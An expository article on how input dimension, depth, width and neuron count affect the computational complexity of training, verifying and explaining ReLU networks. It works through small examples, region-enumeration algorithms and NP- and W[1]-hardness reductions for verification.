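# How depth, width, neuron count and input dimension affect the complexity of training, verifying and explaining ReLU networks

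## The networks, the three tasks and how difficulty is measured

A neural network is a function built from many simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called its bias, and passes on a value computed from the result z. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, the hidden neurons, those between the inputs and the output, pass on max(0, z), which leaves a positive z unchanged and replaces a negative z with zero. Training such a network means choosing weights and biases that fit a set of examples. Verifying it means proving that its outputs stay within prescribed limits for a whole range of inputs. Explaining one of its decisions means finding, for instance, the few input features that determined it.

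All three tasks are computationally hard when networks can have any shape. The difficulty may come from the number of inputs, neurons or layers, or from the width of the layers, and bounding one of these quantities sometimes removes it. Which bound helps depends on the task. For example, exact verification is tractable for networks with few neurons, but exact training remains hard.

### A ReLU network computed by hand

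The neurons of a feedforward network form layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the layer before it as its inputs. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, write the whole network as a chain of such layers. In slightly different symbols, start from the input vector v₀ = x and compute

vᵢ = max(0, Wᵢvᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ) for i = 1, …, ℓ − 1,

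f(x) = W_ℓ · v_(ℓ−1) + b_ℓ.

Here Wᵢ is the weight matrix leading into layer i, bᵢ is that layer's bias vector, and the maximum applies to each entry separately. The output layer has no ReLU, so f(x) can be negative.

A network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and one hidden layer of three neurons is small enough to compute by hand. Let the neurons be

h₁ = max(0, x₁), h₂ = max(0, x₂), h₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1),

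and let the output be f(x₁, x₂) = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − ½. Four inputs give these values:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −½ |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| (2, −1) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1½ |

A neuron is on, or active, at an input if its weighted sum plus bias is positive, and off otherwise. The activation pattern of an input is the set of neurons that are on at that input. At (1, 1) all three neurons are on, and at (0, 0) all three are off. Three neurons could have 2³ = 8 patterns, but only seven occur here, because x₁ + x₂ cannot exceed 1 when neither x₁ nor x₂ is positive.

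Within one pattern, each maximum always returns the same one of its two arguments, so the formula simplifies. Where all three neurons are on, f = x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ½ = ½. Where only the first two are on, f = x₁ + x₂ − ½. A set of inputs that share a pattern is a linear region, and on it the network is a single affine function, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The lines x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 and x₁ + x₂ = 1 cut the plane into the seven regions. The output is continuous across these lines, but its slope changes.

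Six symbols describe the size of a problem:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| d | input dimension: the number of real-valued inputs | 2 |
| ℓ | number of layers, or depth: the hidden layers plus the output layer | 2 |
| w | width: the number of neurons in the largest hidden layer | 3 |
| k | neuron count: all hidden neurons together | 3 |
| m | number of training examples | 4, in the data set below |
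| N | length in bits of the whole input to the problem | varies with the task |

Papers define depth differently. For example, *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the number of hidden layers, so a network of depth 5 in that paper has ℓ = 6 here. The paper measures the size of weights in the usual way for this field, writing them as fractions with numerator and denominator in binary. A weight of one million then adds about 20 bits to N.

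Depth ℓ, width w and neuron count k depend on one another. Every hidden layer has between 1 and w neurons, so k is at least ℓ − 1 and at most (ℓ − 1)w. Bounding k is therefore equivalent to bounding both depth and width. Bounding only one of depth and width leaves the other unbounded. The input dimension d is independent of all three, since even a single hidden neuron can have a thousand inputs.

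### Three decision problems

Complexity theory deals mostly with decision problems, which have a yes or no answer. Adding a threshold γ to the input turns an optimisation problem into a decision problem. For example, the task of finding the smallest error becomes the question of whether an error of at most γ is possible.

For training, Froese and Hertrich (2024), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, state the 2-layer case as follows. The input consists of m examples, each a point xᵢ with d coordinates and a label yᵢ, together with a number k of hidden neurons and a target error γ ≥ 0. The question is whether there are weight vectors uⱼ, biases bⱼ and signs aⱼ, each 1 or −1, for which the function

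φ(x) = a₁·max(0, u₁·x + b₁) + … + a_k·max(0, u_k·x + b_k)

has a total error of at most γ on the m examples. A loss function, such as the squared difference between φ(xᵢ) and yᵢ, measures the error on each one. Output weights other than 1 and −1 would add nothing, since a positive factor can move inside the maximum.

For example, the training data could be (0, 0) with label 0, and (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) with label 1. The network above, without its output bias of −½, fits all four points exactly. One hidden neuron cannot fit them, because its weighted sum plus bias would have to be exactly 1 at the three points with label 1. That forces both weights to be 0 and the bias to be 1, so the output at (0, 0) is also 1. Two neurons are enough, as max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) shows. So for γ = 0 the answer is no at k = 1 and yes at k = 2. With squared loss and γ = 1, the answer is also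 yes at k = 1, because the constant function 1 errs only at (0, 0).

When k is at least m, a network can fit any examples that do not contradict each other, so Froese and Hertrich assume k < m. Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2026), in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*, also pose the problem for deeper networks. In their version, the input includes the architecture, which can be any arrangement of neurons without cycles, and the task is to find its weights and biases. Both versions require the exact minimum error on the given examples. In practice, users ultimately care about error on new data, and practitioners often accept weights that come close to the optimum.

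As stated in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024), the verification problem is to decide, given a network f and two polyhedra P and Q, whether f maps every point of P into Q. A polyhedron is a set described by finitely many linear inequalities, such as a box. For the example network, let P be the unit square, where both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and let Q be the set of numbers up to ½. On the square, f equals min(x₁ + x₂, 1) − ½, so the answer is yes. If P is the whole plane, the answer is no, and the input (2, −1), with output 1½, is a counterexample.

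Engineers want such guarantees for safety-critical systems, and an annual competition compares the tools that provide them. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a typical instance, in which a tool must determine whether a classifier of handwritten digits always gives the same answer when one image changes within a set bound. When two tools disagreed, the organisers accepted a reported violation only if it came with a valid counterexample. They had to define "valid" carefully because rounding can make a counterexample very close to the limit appear or vanish. The exact decision problem has no such borderline cases, since its weights are rational numbers and its arithmetic is exact.

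In the simplest form of verification, P is the whole input space and Q is the set of numbers less than or equal to zero. Its complement, in which the yes and no answers are swapped, is called positivity. This is the problem of deciding whether there is an input x with f(x) > 0. For the example network the answer is yes, because f(1, 0) > 0. Most hardness proofs for verification start from positivity because it has no restriction on the inputs and only a single threshold on the output, so its hardness can't come from a complicated specification.

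Explanation comes in more varieties. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies classifiers whose input features are all 0 or 1 and whose decision is 1 if f(x) ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. A sufficient reason for a decision is a set of features whose values fix that decision, whatever values the other features take. In the paper's example, a journal rejects a paper because it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, whatever the rest of the paper is like. The decision problem is to determine, given a network, an input vector x and a number s, whether some sufficient reason for x has at most s features.

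The example network gives the decision 1 at (1, 1). The single feature x₁ = 1 is a sufficient reason, since the decision at (1, 0) is also 1. At (0, 0) the decision is 0, and changing either feature changes it to 1, so the smallest sufficient reason contains both features. Barceló and colleagues also consider the smallest number of features that one must flip to change the decision (two at (1, 1), one at (0, 0)), and the number of inputs with decision 1 among those that agree with a partly specified input. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2024) study decision trees and similar models in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*. They call a sufficient reason an abductive explanation, and a set of features whose change can alter the decision a contrastive explanation.

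When each of the d features is either 0 or 1, there are only 2^d possible inputs and 2^d sets of features, so an algorithm can try them all. An algorithm cannot do this when verifying over real-valued inputs, because even one feature can take infinitely many values.

### P, NP, coNP and NP-hardness

P contains the decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning at most N^c steps, up to a constant factor, for a fixed exponent c. NP contains those where every yes-instance has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. coNP contains those where every no-instance has a certificate. The competition's rule on counterexamples reflects this difference, since a tool can prove a violation by giving one input, while a proof that no violation exists has no comparably short form in general.

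A counterexample with real coordinates might need infinitely many digits, so membership in NP needs a proof. For positivity of 2-layer networks without biases, Froese, Grillo and Skutella use d − 1 of the hidden neurons as the certificate. The boundaries where these neurons switch on or off meet in a line, and if the network is positive anywhere, it is positive in at least one direction along some such line. A checker computes the line and evaluates the network in both directions.

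Finding a smallest sufficient reason seems to lie outside NP. Checking that a proposed set of features is sufficient requires showing that no change to the other features alters the network's output, which is itself a problem in coNP. Questions of the form "is there a set such that for all inputs" belong to the class Σ₂ᵖ, where certificates can be checked using a solver for NP problems.

A reduction is a polynomial-time translation from one problem to another that maps yes-instances to yes-instances and no-instances to no-instances. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. An NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, which few researchers expect. An NP-hard problem that is in NP is NP-complete, and the complement of an NP-complete problem is coNP-complete.

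The proof that 2-layer positivity is NP-hard is a good specimen of a reduction. Froese, Grillo and Skutella start from a graph, a set of vertices joined by edges, in which each edge carries a positive or negative whole number as its weight. The NP-complete question is whether one can split the vertices into two groups so that the edges running between the groups have a positive total weight. The network has one input xᵢ for each vertex. For each edge between i and j, of weight c, it has two hidden neurons, which together contribute

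c · (max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ) + max(0, xⱼ − xᵢ)) = c · |xᵢ − xⱼ|

to the output. If xᵢ is 1 for the vertices in one group and 0 for those in the other, each edge between the groups contributes its weight, every other edge contributes nothing, and the output is the total weight of the split. The proof then shows that the output at any other input is a combination of such totals with non-negative coefficients. So the network has a positive output somewhere exactly when some split has a positive total.

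### Tractability with a parameter

This reduction turns a graph with 1,000 vertices into a network with 1,000 inputs, so the proof leaves open whether positivity is hard for networks with three inputs. The same gap appears with other measures, such as width. Bournez and colleagues point out that the classical hardness proofs for verification translate logical formulas into networks with one neuron per variable, so they don't settle whether verification is hard when the width stays at a small constant.

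Parameterized complexity theory, which Rodney Downey and Michael Fellows pioneered, measures running time in terms of both the input length N and a parameter p, such as d or k. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if an algorithm solves it in time f(p) · N^c, where f is a computable function and the exponent c does not depend on p. It is in the class XP if an algorithm solves it in polynomial time for each fixed p, with an exponent that may grow with p.

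For constant p, both definitions imply polynomial time, but the running times can differ enormously. If p = 10 and N = 1,000, then 2^p · N is 1,024,000 and N^p is 10^30. A computer that performs a billion steps a second needs about a millisecond for the first and about 30 trillion years for the second. Doubling N doubles the first running time and multiplies the second by 1,024.

An FPT algorithm can still be slow. If f(p) were 2^(2^p), the factor at p = 10 would have 309 digits, and an algorithm that took N^p time would be much faster.

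Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, illustrates the two kinds of behaviour with a pair of graph problems. In Vertex Cover the question is whether some p vertices touch every edge of the graph. An algorithm can pick any edge that it has not yet covered. One of the two endpoints must be in the solution, so it tries both, and in each case it continues with a budget of p − 1. After p rounds there are at most 2^p branches, each of which takes polynomial time. For p = 10 that is 1,024 branches, whether the graph has a hundred vertices or a million. (Even 2^p is not the best possible. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published subexponential algorithms for the logic problem 3-SAT, which refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that no such algorithm exists. As *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains, a subexponential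 algorithm for 3-SAT implies one for Vertex Cover.)

Clique is the problem of deciding whether a graph has p vertices that are all joined to one another. No edge or vertex narrows the choice to two candidates. The obvious algorithm checks every set of p vertices, and a graph with 1,000 vertices has about 2.6 × 10^23 sets of size 10. Faster algorithms exist, but the exponent of the graph size in their running times always grows with p. Clique is in XP, and almost no one believes it is FPT.

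Carrying this belief over to other problems requires a stricter kind of reduction, called a parameterized reduction. It must preserve yes and no answers, run in FPT time, and produce a new parameter bounded by a function of the old parameter alone. Clique and Vertex Cover show why the last condition is needed. Replace a graph on n vertices by its complement, which has an edge exactly where the original has none. The original has a clique of p vertices exactly when the complement has a vertex cover of n − p vertices. This is a valid polynomial-time reduction, but for n = 1,000 and p = 10 it turns a parameter of 10 into one of 990. The branching algorithm for Vertex Cover would then face up to 2^990 branches, so it does not give a fast algorithm for Clique.

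The W-hierarchy is an ordered series of classes of presumably intractable problems. Its definition uses Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates whose inputs are true or false. A gate is large if it has at least three incoming wires, and the weft of a circuit is the largest number of large gates on any path from an input to the output. A problem is in W[t] if a parameterized reduction turns it into the question of whether a given circuit of weft t and some constant depth outputs "true" for some input with exactly p true values.

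Clique needs only weft 1. The circuit has one input for each vertex, a small group of gates for each pair of vertices without an edge, which checks that the two are not both true, and one large AND over all these checks. Dominating Set, where the question is whether some p vertices include or neighbour every vertex, is a natural problem of weft 2: a large OR for each vertex, and a large AND over the results. With no limit on weft or depth the class is W[P]. The classes satisfy

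FPT ⊆ W[1] ⊆ W[2] ⊆ … ⊆ W[P] ⊆ XP.

FPT and XP are provably different, so at least one of these inclusions is strict, and most researchers expect that all are. A problem is W[t]-hard if every problem in W[t] has a parameterized reduction to it. Clique is W[1]-hard, so a parameterized reduction from Clique to a problem about networks shows that the network problem is not FPT unless FPT = W[1]. As Molter notes, the assumption FPT ≠ W[1] plays the same role in parameterized complexity as P ≠ NP does in classical complexity.

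A problem is para-NP-hard if it is NP-hard even with the parameter fixed at some constant. For example, colouring the vertices of a graph so that neighbours differ is para-NP-hard in the number of colours, because it is already NP-hard with three. Such a problem is not even in XP unless P = NP. This distinction matters to a user with a small network. A problem that is W[1]-hard in the input dimension d but in XP may well be manageable for d = 2 or 3, although the running time rises quickly with each further input. If the problem is already NP-hard at d = 2, a low input dimension does not help on its own. One can also combine several measures into a joint parameter, such as d + k, and a problem that is hard for each separately may be FPT for their sum.

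Whether real instances have small parameters is partly an empirical question. *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality* (Froese, Hertrich and Niedermeier, 2021) justifies its focus on d by the common assumption that real data, even with many coordinates, lie on a surface of low dimension. If the surface is flat, one can lower d by rewriting the examples in fewer coordinates without changing the training problem. Since m points always lie in a flat space of dimension at most m − 1, ten images of 784 pixels each never need more than nine coordinates. A curved surface doesn't allow this exact rewriting, so an algorithm that is fast for small d doesn't directly benefit from the surface's low dimension.

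In verification, the specification can make d small even when the network has many inputs. If it allows only three pixels of an image to vary, the other pixels are constants that can be merged into the biases of the first layer, leaving a network with three inputs. Practitioners often choose a small depth because shallow networks are simpler and easier to train. Small width is less common in practice, but Bournez and colleagues regard it as a reasonable abstraction of very deep architectures that repeat blocks of a fixed width.

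## Exact verification by listing linear regions

A ReLU network is an affine function on each linear region, and affine functions are easy to verify using linear programming, which takes polynomial time to maximise a weighted sum of variables subject to linear inequalities. A verifier, a program that decides whether f maps P into Q, can therefore check the regions one at a time. The total running time depends on how many regions there are and how long they take to find.

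### Fixing each neuron on or off

The simplest method tries all 2^k ways of marking the k hidden neurons as on or off, without first finding the regions. For a neuron with weighted sum plus bias z and output y, the verifier adds the constraints z ≥ 0 and y = z if the neuron is marked on, or z ≤ 0 and y = 0 if it is marked off. Both cases allow z = 0, which is harmless because y is then 0 in both. Together with the inequalities that define P, these constraints form a linear program about as large as the network. For each inequality that defines Q, the verifier maximises the relevant combination of outputs and compares the result with the limit.

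Take the network from the previous section, f = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − ½, and ask whether f stays at or below ½ on the whole plane. Three of its eight markings show what can happen:

- With h₁ and h₂ on and h₃ off, the conditions are x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. Here f = x₁ + x₂ − ½, and its maximum is ½, which is within the limit.
- With only h₃ on, x₁ and x₂ must be at most 0 while their sum is at least 1. No input satisfies this, so the verifier moves on.
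- With only h₁ on, f = x₁ − ½. It has no upper limit, because x₁ can grow as long as x₂ falls with it. The counterexample (2, −1) belongs to this marking.

Katz and colleagues tried to prove that finding a violation is in NP by using the violating input as the certificate, but they didn't show that its coordinates fit into polynomially many bits. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired the proof by using an activation pattern instead, which fits into k bits and can be checked with one linear program. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, point out that the missing bound then follows, because a linear program with rational coefficients that has an optimal solution also has one of polynomial size, so some violating input is short too. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision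 Problems*, traces such certificate arguments to a theorem about the logic of real addition that Sontag proved in 1985, of which they are the simplest case.

The method takes 2^k · poly(N) time, where poly(N) is a polynomial in N, so exact verification is FPT in the neuron count. At a thousand linear programs a second, verifying a network with 20 hidden neurons takes about 17 minutes, and verifying one with 40 takes about 35 years. The input dimension and the size of the weights affect only the polynomial factor. Since k is at most (ℓ − 1)w, verification is also FPT in depth and width together. Bounding only one of them is not enough, because the previous section's reduction shows hardness with a single hidden layer, and Bournez and colleagues prove that finding a violation is NP-complete for networks of unbounded depth with width 4 and one input.

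A neuron whose weighted sum keeps the same sign throughout P needs no case distinction, so only the neurons that can switch within P count towards the exponent, and there may be fewer than k of these. Practical verifiers may also pass the whole case distinction to a solver for mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs where some variables must be whole numbers. Each neuron gets a variable that is 0 if the neuron is on and 1 if it is off. This translation needs an upper and a lower bound on every neuron's weighted sum. Sälzer and Lange note that these bounds are only guaranteed to exist if P bounds every input. The worst-case running time is still exponential in k.

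### How many patterns occur

Most markings fit no input at all when d is small. Each neuron in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a hyperplane, which is a point if d = 1, a line if d = 2 and a plane if d = 3. So the question is how many cells w hyperplanes can cut the input space into. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, use the answer that Zaslavsky gave in 1975. The number of cells is at most

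C(w, 0) + C(w, 1) + … + C(w, d),

where C(w, i) is the number of ways to choose i hyperplanes out of w. The maximum occurs when the hyperplanes are in general position, which means that shifting them slightly doesn't change the number of cells.

For lines in the plane, this follows from adding the lines one at a time. Two lines make at most four cells. A third line crosses them in at most two points, which divide it into at most three pieces, and each piece splits one existing cell in two. Three lines therefore make at most seven cells, the number in the example network. In the same way, the kth line adds at most k cells, so twenty neurons with two inputs give at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 211 regions, although there are 1,048,576 markings. The same argument applies in higher dimensions, where the existing hyperplanes cut each new one into cells of one dimension fewer.

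For fixed d, the sum is O(w^d), meaning at most a constant times w^d. The sum grows quickly with d. The same 20 neurons can produce 616,666 regions when d = 10, more than half of all markings, and every marking can occur once d reaches 20. In their paper on injectivity, Froese and colleagues give the exponential part of the running time for one layer as the smaller of 2^w and w^d.

A second hidden layer subdivides the regions created by the first. Within each region, the first layer's outputs are affine functions of the input x, so every second-layer neuron switches along a hyperplane. The affine functions are different in the neighbouring region, so the hyperplane continues there at another angle or not at all. The second layer can therefore split each region differently, into as many as O(w^d) pieces. The table gives the resulting upper bounds.

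| Hidden layers | Markings (2^k) | Regions, d = 2 | Regions, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one of 20 neurons | 1,048,576 | 211 | 616,666 |
| one of 40 neurons | about 1.1 trillion | 821 | about 1.2 billion |
| two of 20 neurons | about 1.1 trillion | 211² = 44,521 | about 380 billion |

For a network with ten inputs and two layers, the bound is still about a third of the number of markings, so there may be little to gain from listing regions.

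The product in the last row assumes that every region breaks into the maximum number of pieces, which is often impossible. Where all first-layer neurons are off, the second layer receives constant inputs and does not divide the region. Where only one is on, the first layer's output varies along a single direction, so the next layer's hyperplanes are parallel and 20 of them make at most 21 pieces instead of 211. A narrow layer near the input therefore limits how many regions all later layers can create, a bottleneck effect that the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) credits Serra and colleagues with identifying. When Serra and colleagues counted the regions of small trained digit-recognition networks, the counts changed with the layer widths much as their bound did.

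No efficient algorithm is known for counting linear regions exactly. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) prove that the problem is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, which makes it at least as hard as counting the certificates of any problem in NP.

### The ComputeRegions algorithm

An algorithm can use these bounds only if it finds the regions without trying all the markings. Froese and colleagues, in the September 2026 version of their paper on zonotope containment and verification, give a short algorithm, ComputeRegions, that works through the network one layer at a time. For each region, it stores an affine map (A, a) and a system of inequalities (C, c). The map gives the weighted sums of the next layer, including biases, as Ax + a, and the region is the set of inputs x with Cx + c ≥ 0. The algorithm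 is as follows, where i is the number of the current hidden layer.

1. Begin with a list R₀ that contains one region, the whole input space. Its map is (W₁, b₁), and its inequalities are the empty condition 0 ≥ 0.
2. Carry out lines 3 to 10 for each hidden layer i = 1, …, ℓ − 1.
3. Start an empty list Rᵢ.
4. Take each region in Rᵢ₋₁ in turn, with its map (A, a) and its inequalities (C, c).
5. Call a routine named CellPatterns. It considers the hyperplanes on which an entry of Ax + a is zero, one for each neuron of layer i, and lists the cells into which they cut the input space. It returns each cell as the set I of neurons that are on there.
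6. Take each set I in turn.
7. Extend the region's inequalities. The entries of Ax + a must be at least 0 for the neurons in I and at most 0 for the others.
8. Test whether the inputs that satisfy the extended system form a d-dimensional set. If they do not, drop this I.
9. If they do, compute the map for the next layer. Replace the rows of A and the entries of a that belong to neurons outside I by zeros, multiply both by Wᵢ₊₁, and add bᵢ₊₁ to the constant part.
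10. Add the new map and the extended inequalities to Rᵢ.
11. After the last hidden layer, return the final list. Its maps now include the output layer, so each one gives f itself on its region.

The algorithm is correct because line 9 always computes the exact affine map on the new region, so line 5 can process the next layer as if it were the first.

Serra and colleagues use an example network that is small enough to work through in full. It has one input x. The first hidden layer has the neurons g₁ = max(0, x) and g₂ = max(0, 1 − x), and the second has the neuron g₃ = max(0, 4g₁ + 2g₂ − 3). Let the output be f = g₃ − 1.

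In the first round the boundaries are x = 0 and x = 1, which make three cells. The neurons that are on are g₂ in the left cell, both in the middle and g₁ on the right. Line 9 then computes the weighted sum of g₃ in each, which is −2x − 1 on the left, 2x − 1 in the middle and 4x − 3 on the right. In the second round −2x − 1 changes sign at −½ and splits the left region, and 2x − 1 changes sign at ½ and splits the middle one. The third sum, 4x − 3, changes sign at ¾, which lies outside the right region. CellPatterns still returns both x ≤ ¾ and x ≥ ¾, because it ignores the region's own inequalities. Line 8 drops the first of these, since no number is both at most ¾ and at least 1. Five regions remain, out of a possible 3 · 2 = 6:

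| Region | f(x) |
|---|---|
| x ≤ −½ | −2x − 2 |
| −½ ≤ x ≤ 0 | −1 |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ ½ | −1 |
| ½ ≤ x ≤ 1 | 2x − 2 |
| x ≥ 1 | 4x − 4 |

The second and third regions have the same function but different patterns, so under some definitions they would count as one linear region. Stargalla and colleagues found six conflicting definitions in the literature. Even when each pattern counts separately, some regions can be flat, like a line in the plane. One of their examples has seven patterns, but only five belong to full-dimensional regions. ComputeRegions leaves out the flat regions. The full-dimensional ones still determine f everywhere, because together with their boundaries they cover the whole input space and f is continuous.

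A method that Edelsbrunner and colleagues published in 1986 lists the O(w^d) cells in line 5 in O(w^d) time. The test in line 8 is a linear program that checks whether some input strictly satisfies all the non-trivial inequalities. There are at most iw of these inequalities, so the test takes polynomial time, as do the matrix products in line 9. Each region in Rᵢ₋₁ produces O(w^d) regions in Rᵢ, so Rᵢ has at most on the order of w^(id) entries. The last hidden layer dominates the total running time, which is w^((ℓ−1)d) · poly(N).

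### Answering questions from the list

To decide whether f maps P into Q, the verifier intersects each region with P and solves one linear program for each inequality of Q, as in the first method. In the small example, let P be the interval from −1 to 1 and Q the numbers up to 0. The maxima of f over the parts of the five regions inside P are 0, −1, −1, 0 and 0, so the property holds. The largest of these values is the maximum of f over P. Maximising a network over a polyhedron therefore takes the same time as verifying it, provided the maximum exists.

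Deciding positivity takes only one linear program per region. In the example, the answer is yes, since 4x − 4 is positive for x > 1.

When the input dimension is very small, one can maximise a network with one hidden layer over a box without linear programs. The maximum always lies at a corner of some cell, and in three dimensions a corner is a point where three planes meet. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) uses this method on networks with three inputs and 32 hidden neurons. The neurons contribute 32 planes and the faces of the box another six, so there are C(38, 3) = 8,436 triples to check. The first method would have to check about 4.3 billion markings.

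To decide whether f is surjective, meaning that it takes every real value, it is enough to test f₀ and −f₀ for positivity, where f₀ is the network with all its biases set to zero. This works because f₀(λx) = λf₀(x) for every λ ≥ 0, and f differs from f₀ by at most a constant. If f₀ is positive at one input and negative at another, f goes to plus infinity in one direction and to minus infinity in the other, so by continuity it takes every value in between. If f₀ is never negative, f is bounded below, and if f₀ is never positive, f is bounded above, so in either case f isn't surjective. In the example, f₀ is 4x for positive x and −2x for negative x. It is never negative, so f isn't surjective, and its values never fall below −1.

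The Lipschitz constant is the smallest number L for which the outputs at any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between the inputs. A straight path between two inputs passes through finitely many regions, and in each region the size of the gradient limits how fast the output can change. The Lipschitz constant is therefore the size of the largest gradient in the list. The slopes in the example are −2, 0, 0, 2 and 4, so the constant is 4. For the two-input network h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − ½, the largest gradient is (1, 1), so the constant is √2 under Euclidean distance. A different distance requires a different measure of gradient size, but the list of regions stays the same.

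### Small input dimension and small depth

For any fixed depth, the exponent (ℓ − 1)d depends only on d, so all these problems are in XP for the input dimension. If the depth also varies, they are in XP for the product ℓd. A network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons has at most 500,501 regions. Solving one linear program per region, at a thousand per second, takes about eight minutes, whereas trying all 2^1000 markings is infeasible. With two inputs and five hidden layers of 100 neurons each, the bound rises to about 3 × 10^18 regions. The cell bound is also useful in training, because it limits the number of ways a layer can divide the training examples.

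The running time of ComputeRegions has d in the exponent of w, so the algorithm does not make verification fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in d. A better algorithm is unlikely to remove d from the exponent, because positivity is W[1]-hard in d even for networks with one hidden layer.

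## Verification with few inputs and one hidden layer

In their 2026 paper on zonotope containment, Froese and colleagues proved that positivity is W[1]-hard in the input dimension d for networks with one hidden layer. Earlier reductions had shown that verification is hard for simpler and simpler networks, but they all allowed an unlimited number of inputs.

### From many outputs to one

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, presented an exact verifier together with a proof that finding a violation is NP-hard. They reduce from 3-SAT. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. The network has one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. For the clause above it computes

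1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − (1 − x₃)),

which is 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 if none is. Thanks to the maximum, a clause with two or three true parts still counts only once. One output adds up these values, and the specification requires the total to equal the number of clauses.

The inputs are real numbers, however, and linear inequalities cannot restrict them to 0 and 1 alone. Katz and colleagues therefore gave the network a further output for each variable x, equal to max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a small ε, and required it to lie between 0 and ε. This was meant to exclude inputs far from 0 and 1. As Sälzer and Lange point out, it excludes nothing between 0 and 1. At x = ½, for example, both terms are 0, which is within the limits. Katz and colleagues repaired the proof in a later version. Sälzer and Lange have a different repair, which replaces the extra output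 with

max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½.

This equals |x − ½| − ½, so it is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. The repaired reduction needs only one hidden layer but has d + 1 outputs, one for each variable and one for the clauses.

Sälzer and Lange then merged all the outputs into one. For a formula with d variables, their network computes

f(x) = |x₁ − ½| + … + |x_d − ½| − (the sum of the clause penalties).

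Each absolute value takes two hidden neurons. Each clause takes one, which computes a penalty such as max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − (1 − x₃)). The question is whether some input in the unit cube [0, 1]ᵈ gives the output d/2. On the cube, each absolute value is at most ½, and it equals ½ only when its coordinate is 0 or 1. The penalties can only lower the total, so f reaches d/2 exactly when every coordinate is 0 or 1 and the input satisfies every clause.

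If the formula is unsatisfiable and each clause contains three different variables, the output is at most d/2 − 1, even for inputs between 0 and 1. To see this, round every input to the nearer of 0 and 1. The rounded values violate some clause, giving it a penalty of 1. If the three actual inputs in that clause differ from their rounded values by a total of e, the penalty may fall to 1 − e, but the absolute values for those inputs also fall by a total of e. A single threshold on the output therefore separates satisfiable from unsatisfiable formulas.

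In another reduction, Sälzer and Lange restrict the weights instead of the shape. They prove NP-hardness for deeper networks in which every weight and bias is −c, 0 or d, where c and d can be any fixed positive rationals.

Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2025) showed in *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)*, the conference version of their paper on injectivity, that the choice of input set in the specification does not affect the complexity of verifying networks with one hidden layer and one output. The full paper describes this case as previously open, although Sälzer and Lange's reduction already covers it for inputs in the unit cube.

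The proof starts from positivity for 2-layer networks without biases, which is NP-complete by the reduction from weighted graphs in the first section. Such a network satisfies f(λx) = λf(x) for every λ ≥ 0, so if its output is positive anywhere, it is positive at inputs arbitrarily close to the origin. Let S be any input set that contains a small ball around some point z, and let t be any threshold. Adding suitable hidden biases and an output bias of t gives a network that computes f(x − z) + t. This network exceeds t somewhere in S exactly when f is positive somewhere. Deciding whether a 2-layer network stays at or below t on S is therefore coNP-hard for every such S and t.

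Shrinking the set of allowed inputs therefore doesn't help in the worst case, but it can help a great deal in practice. Katz and colleagues tested a deeper network with 300 hidden neurons from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. At one test point, their verifier took 14,560 seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.1 in each input alters the network's decision, but only 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01. Around an ordinary input, most neurons switch on or off some distance away, so fewer of them switch inside a smaller ball. In the hard instances, all neurons switch at z itself, so even a tiny ball around z leaves every neuron undecided.

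### Encoding a graph in a few inputs

In all of these reductions, the number of inputs grows with the number of variables in a formula or vertices in a graph, so they don't show that verification is hard for networks with ten inputs. A parameterized reduction has to encode a large graph with only a few inputs.

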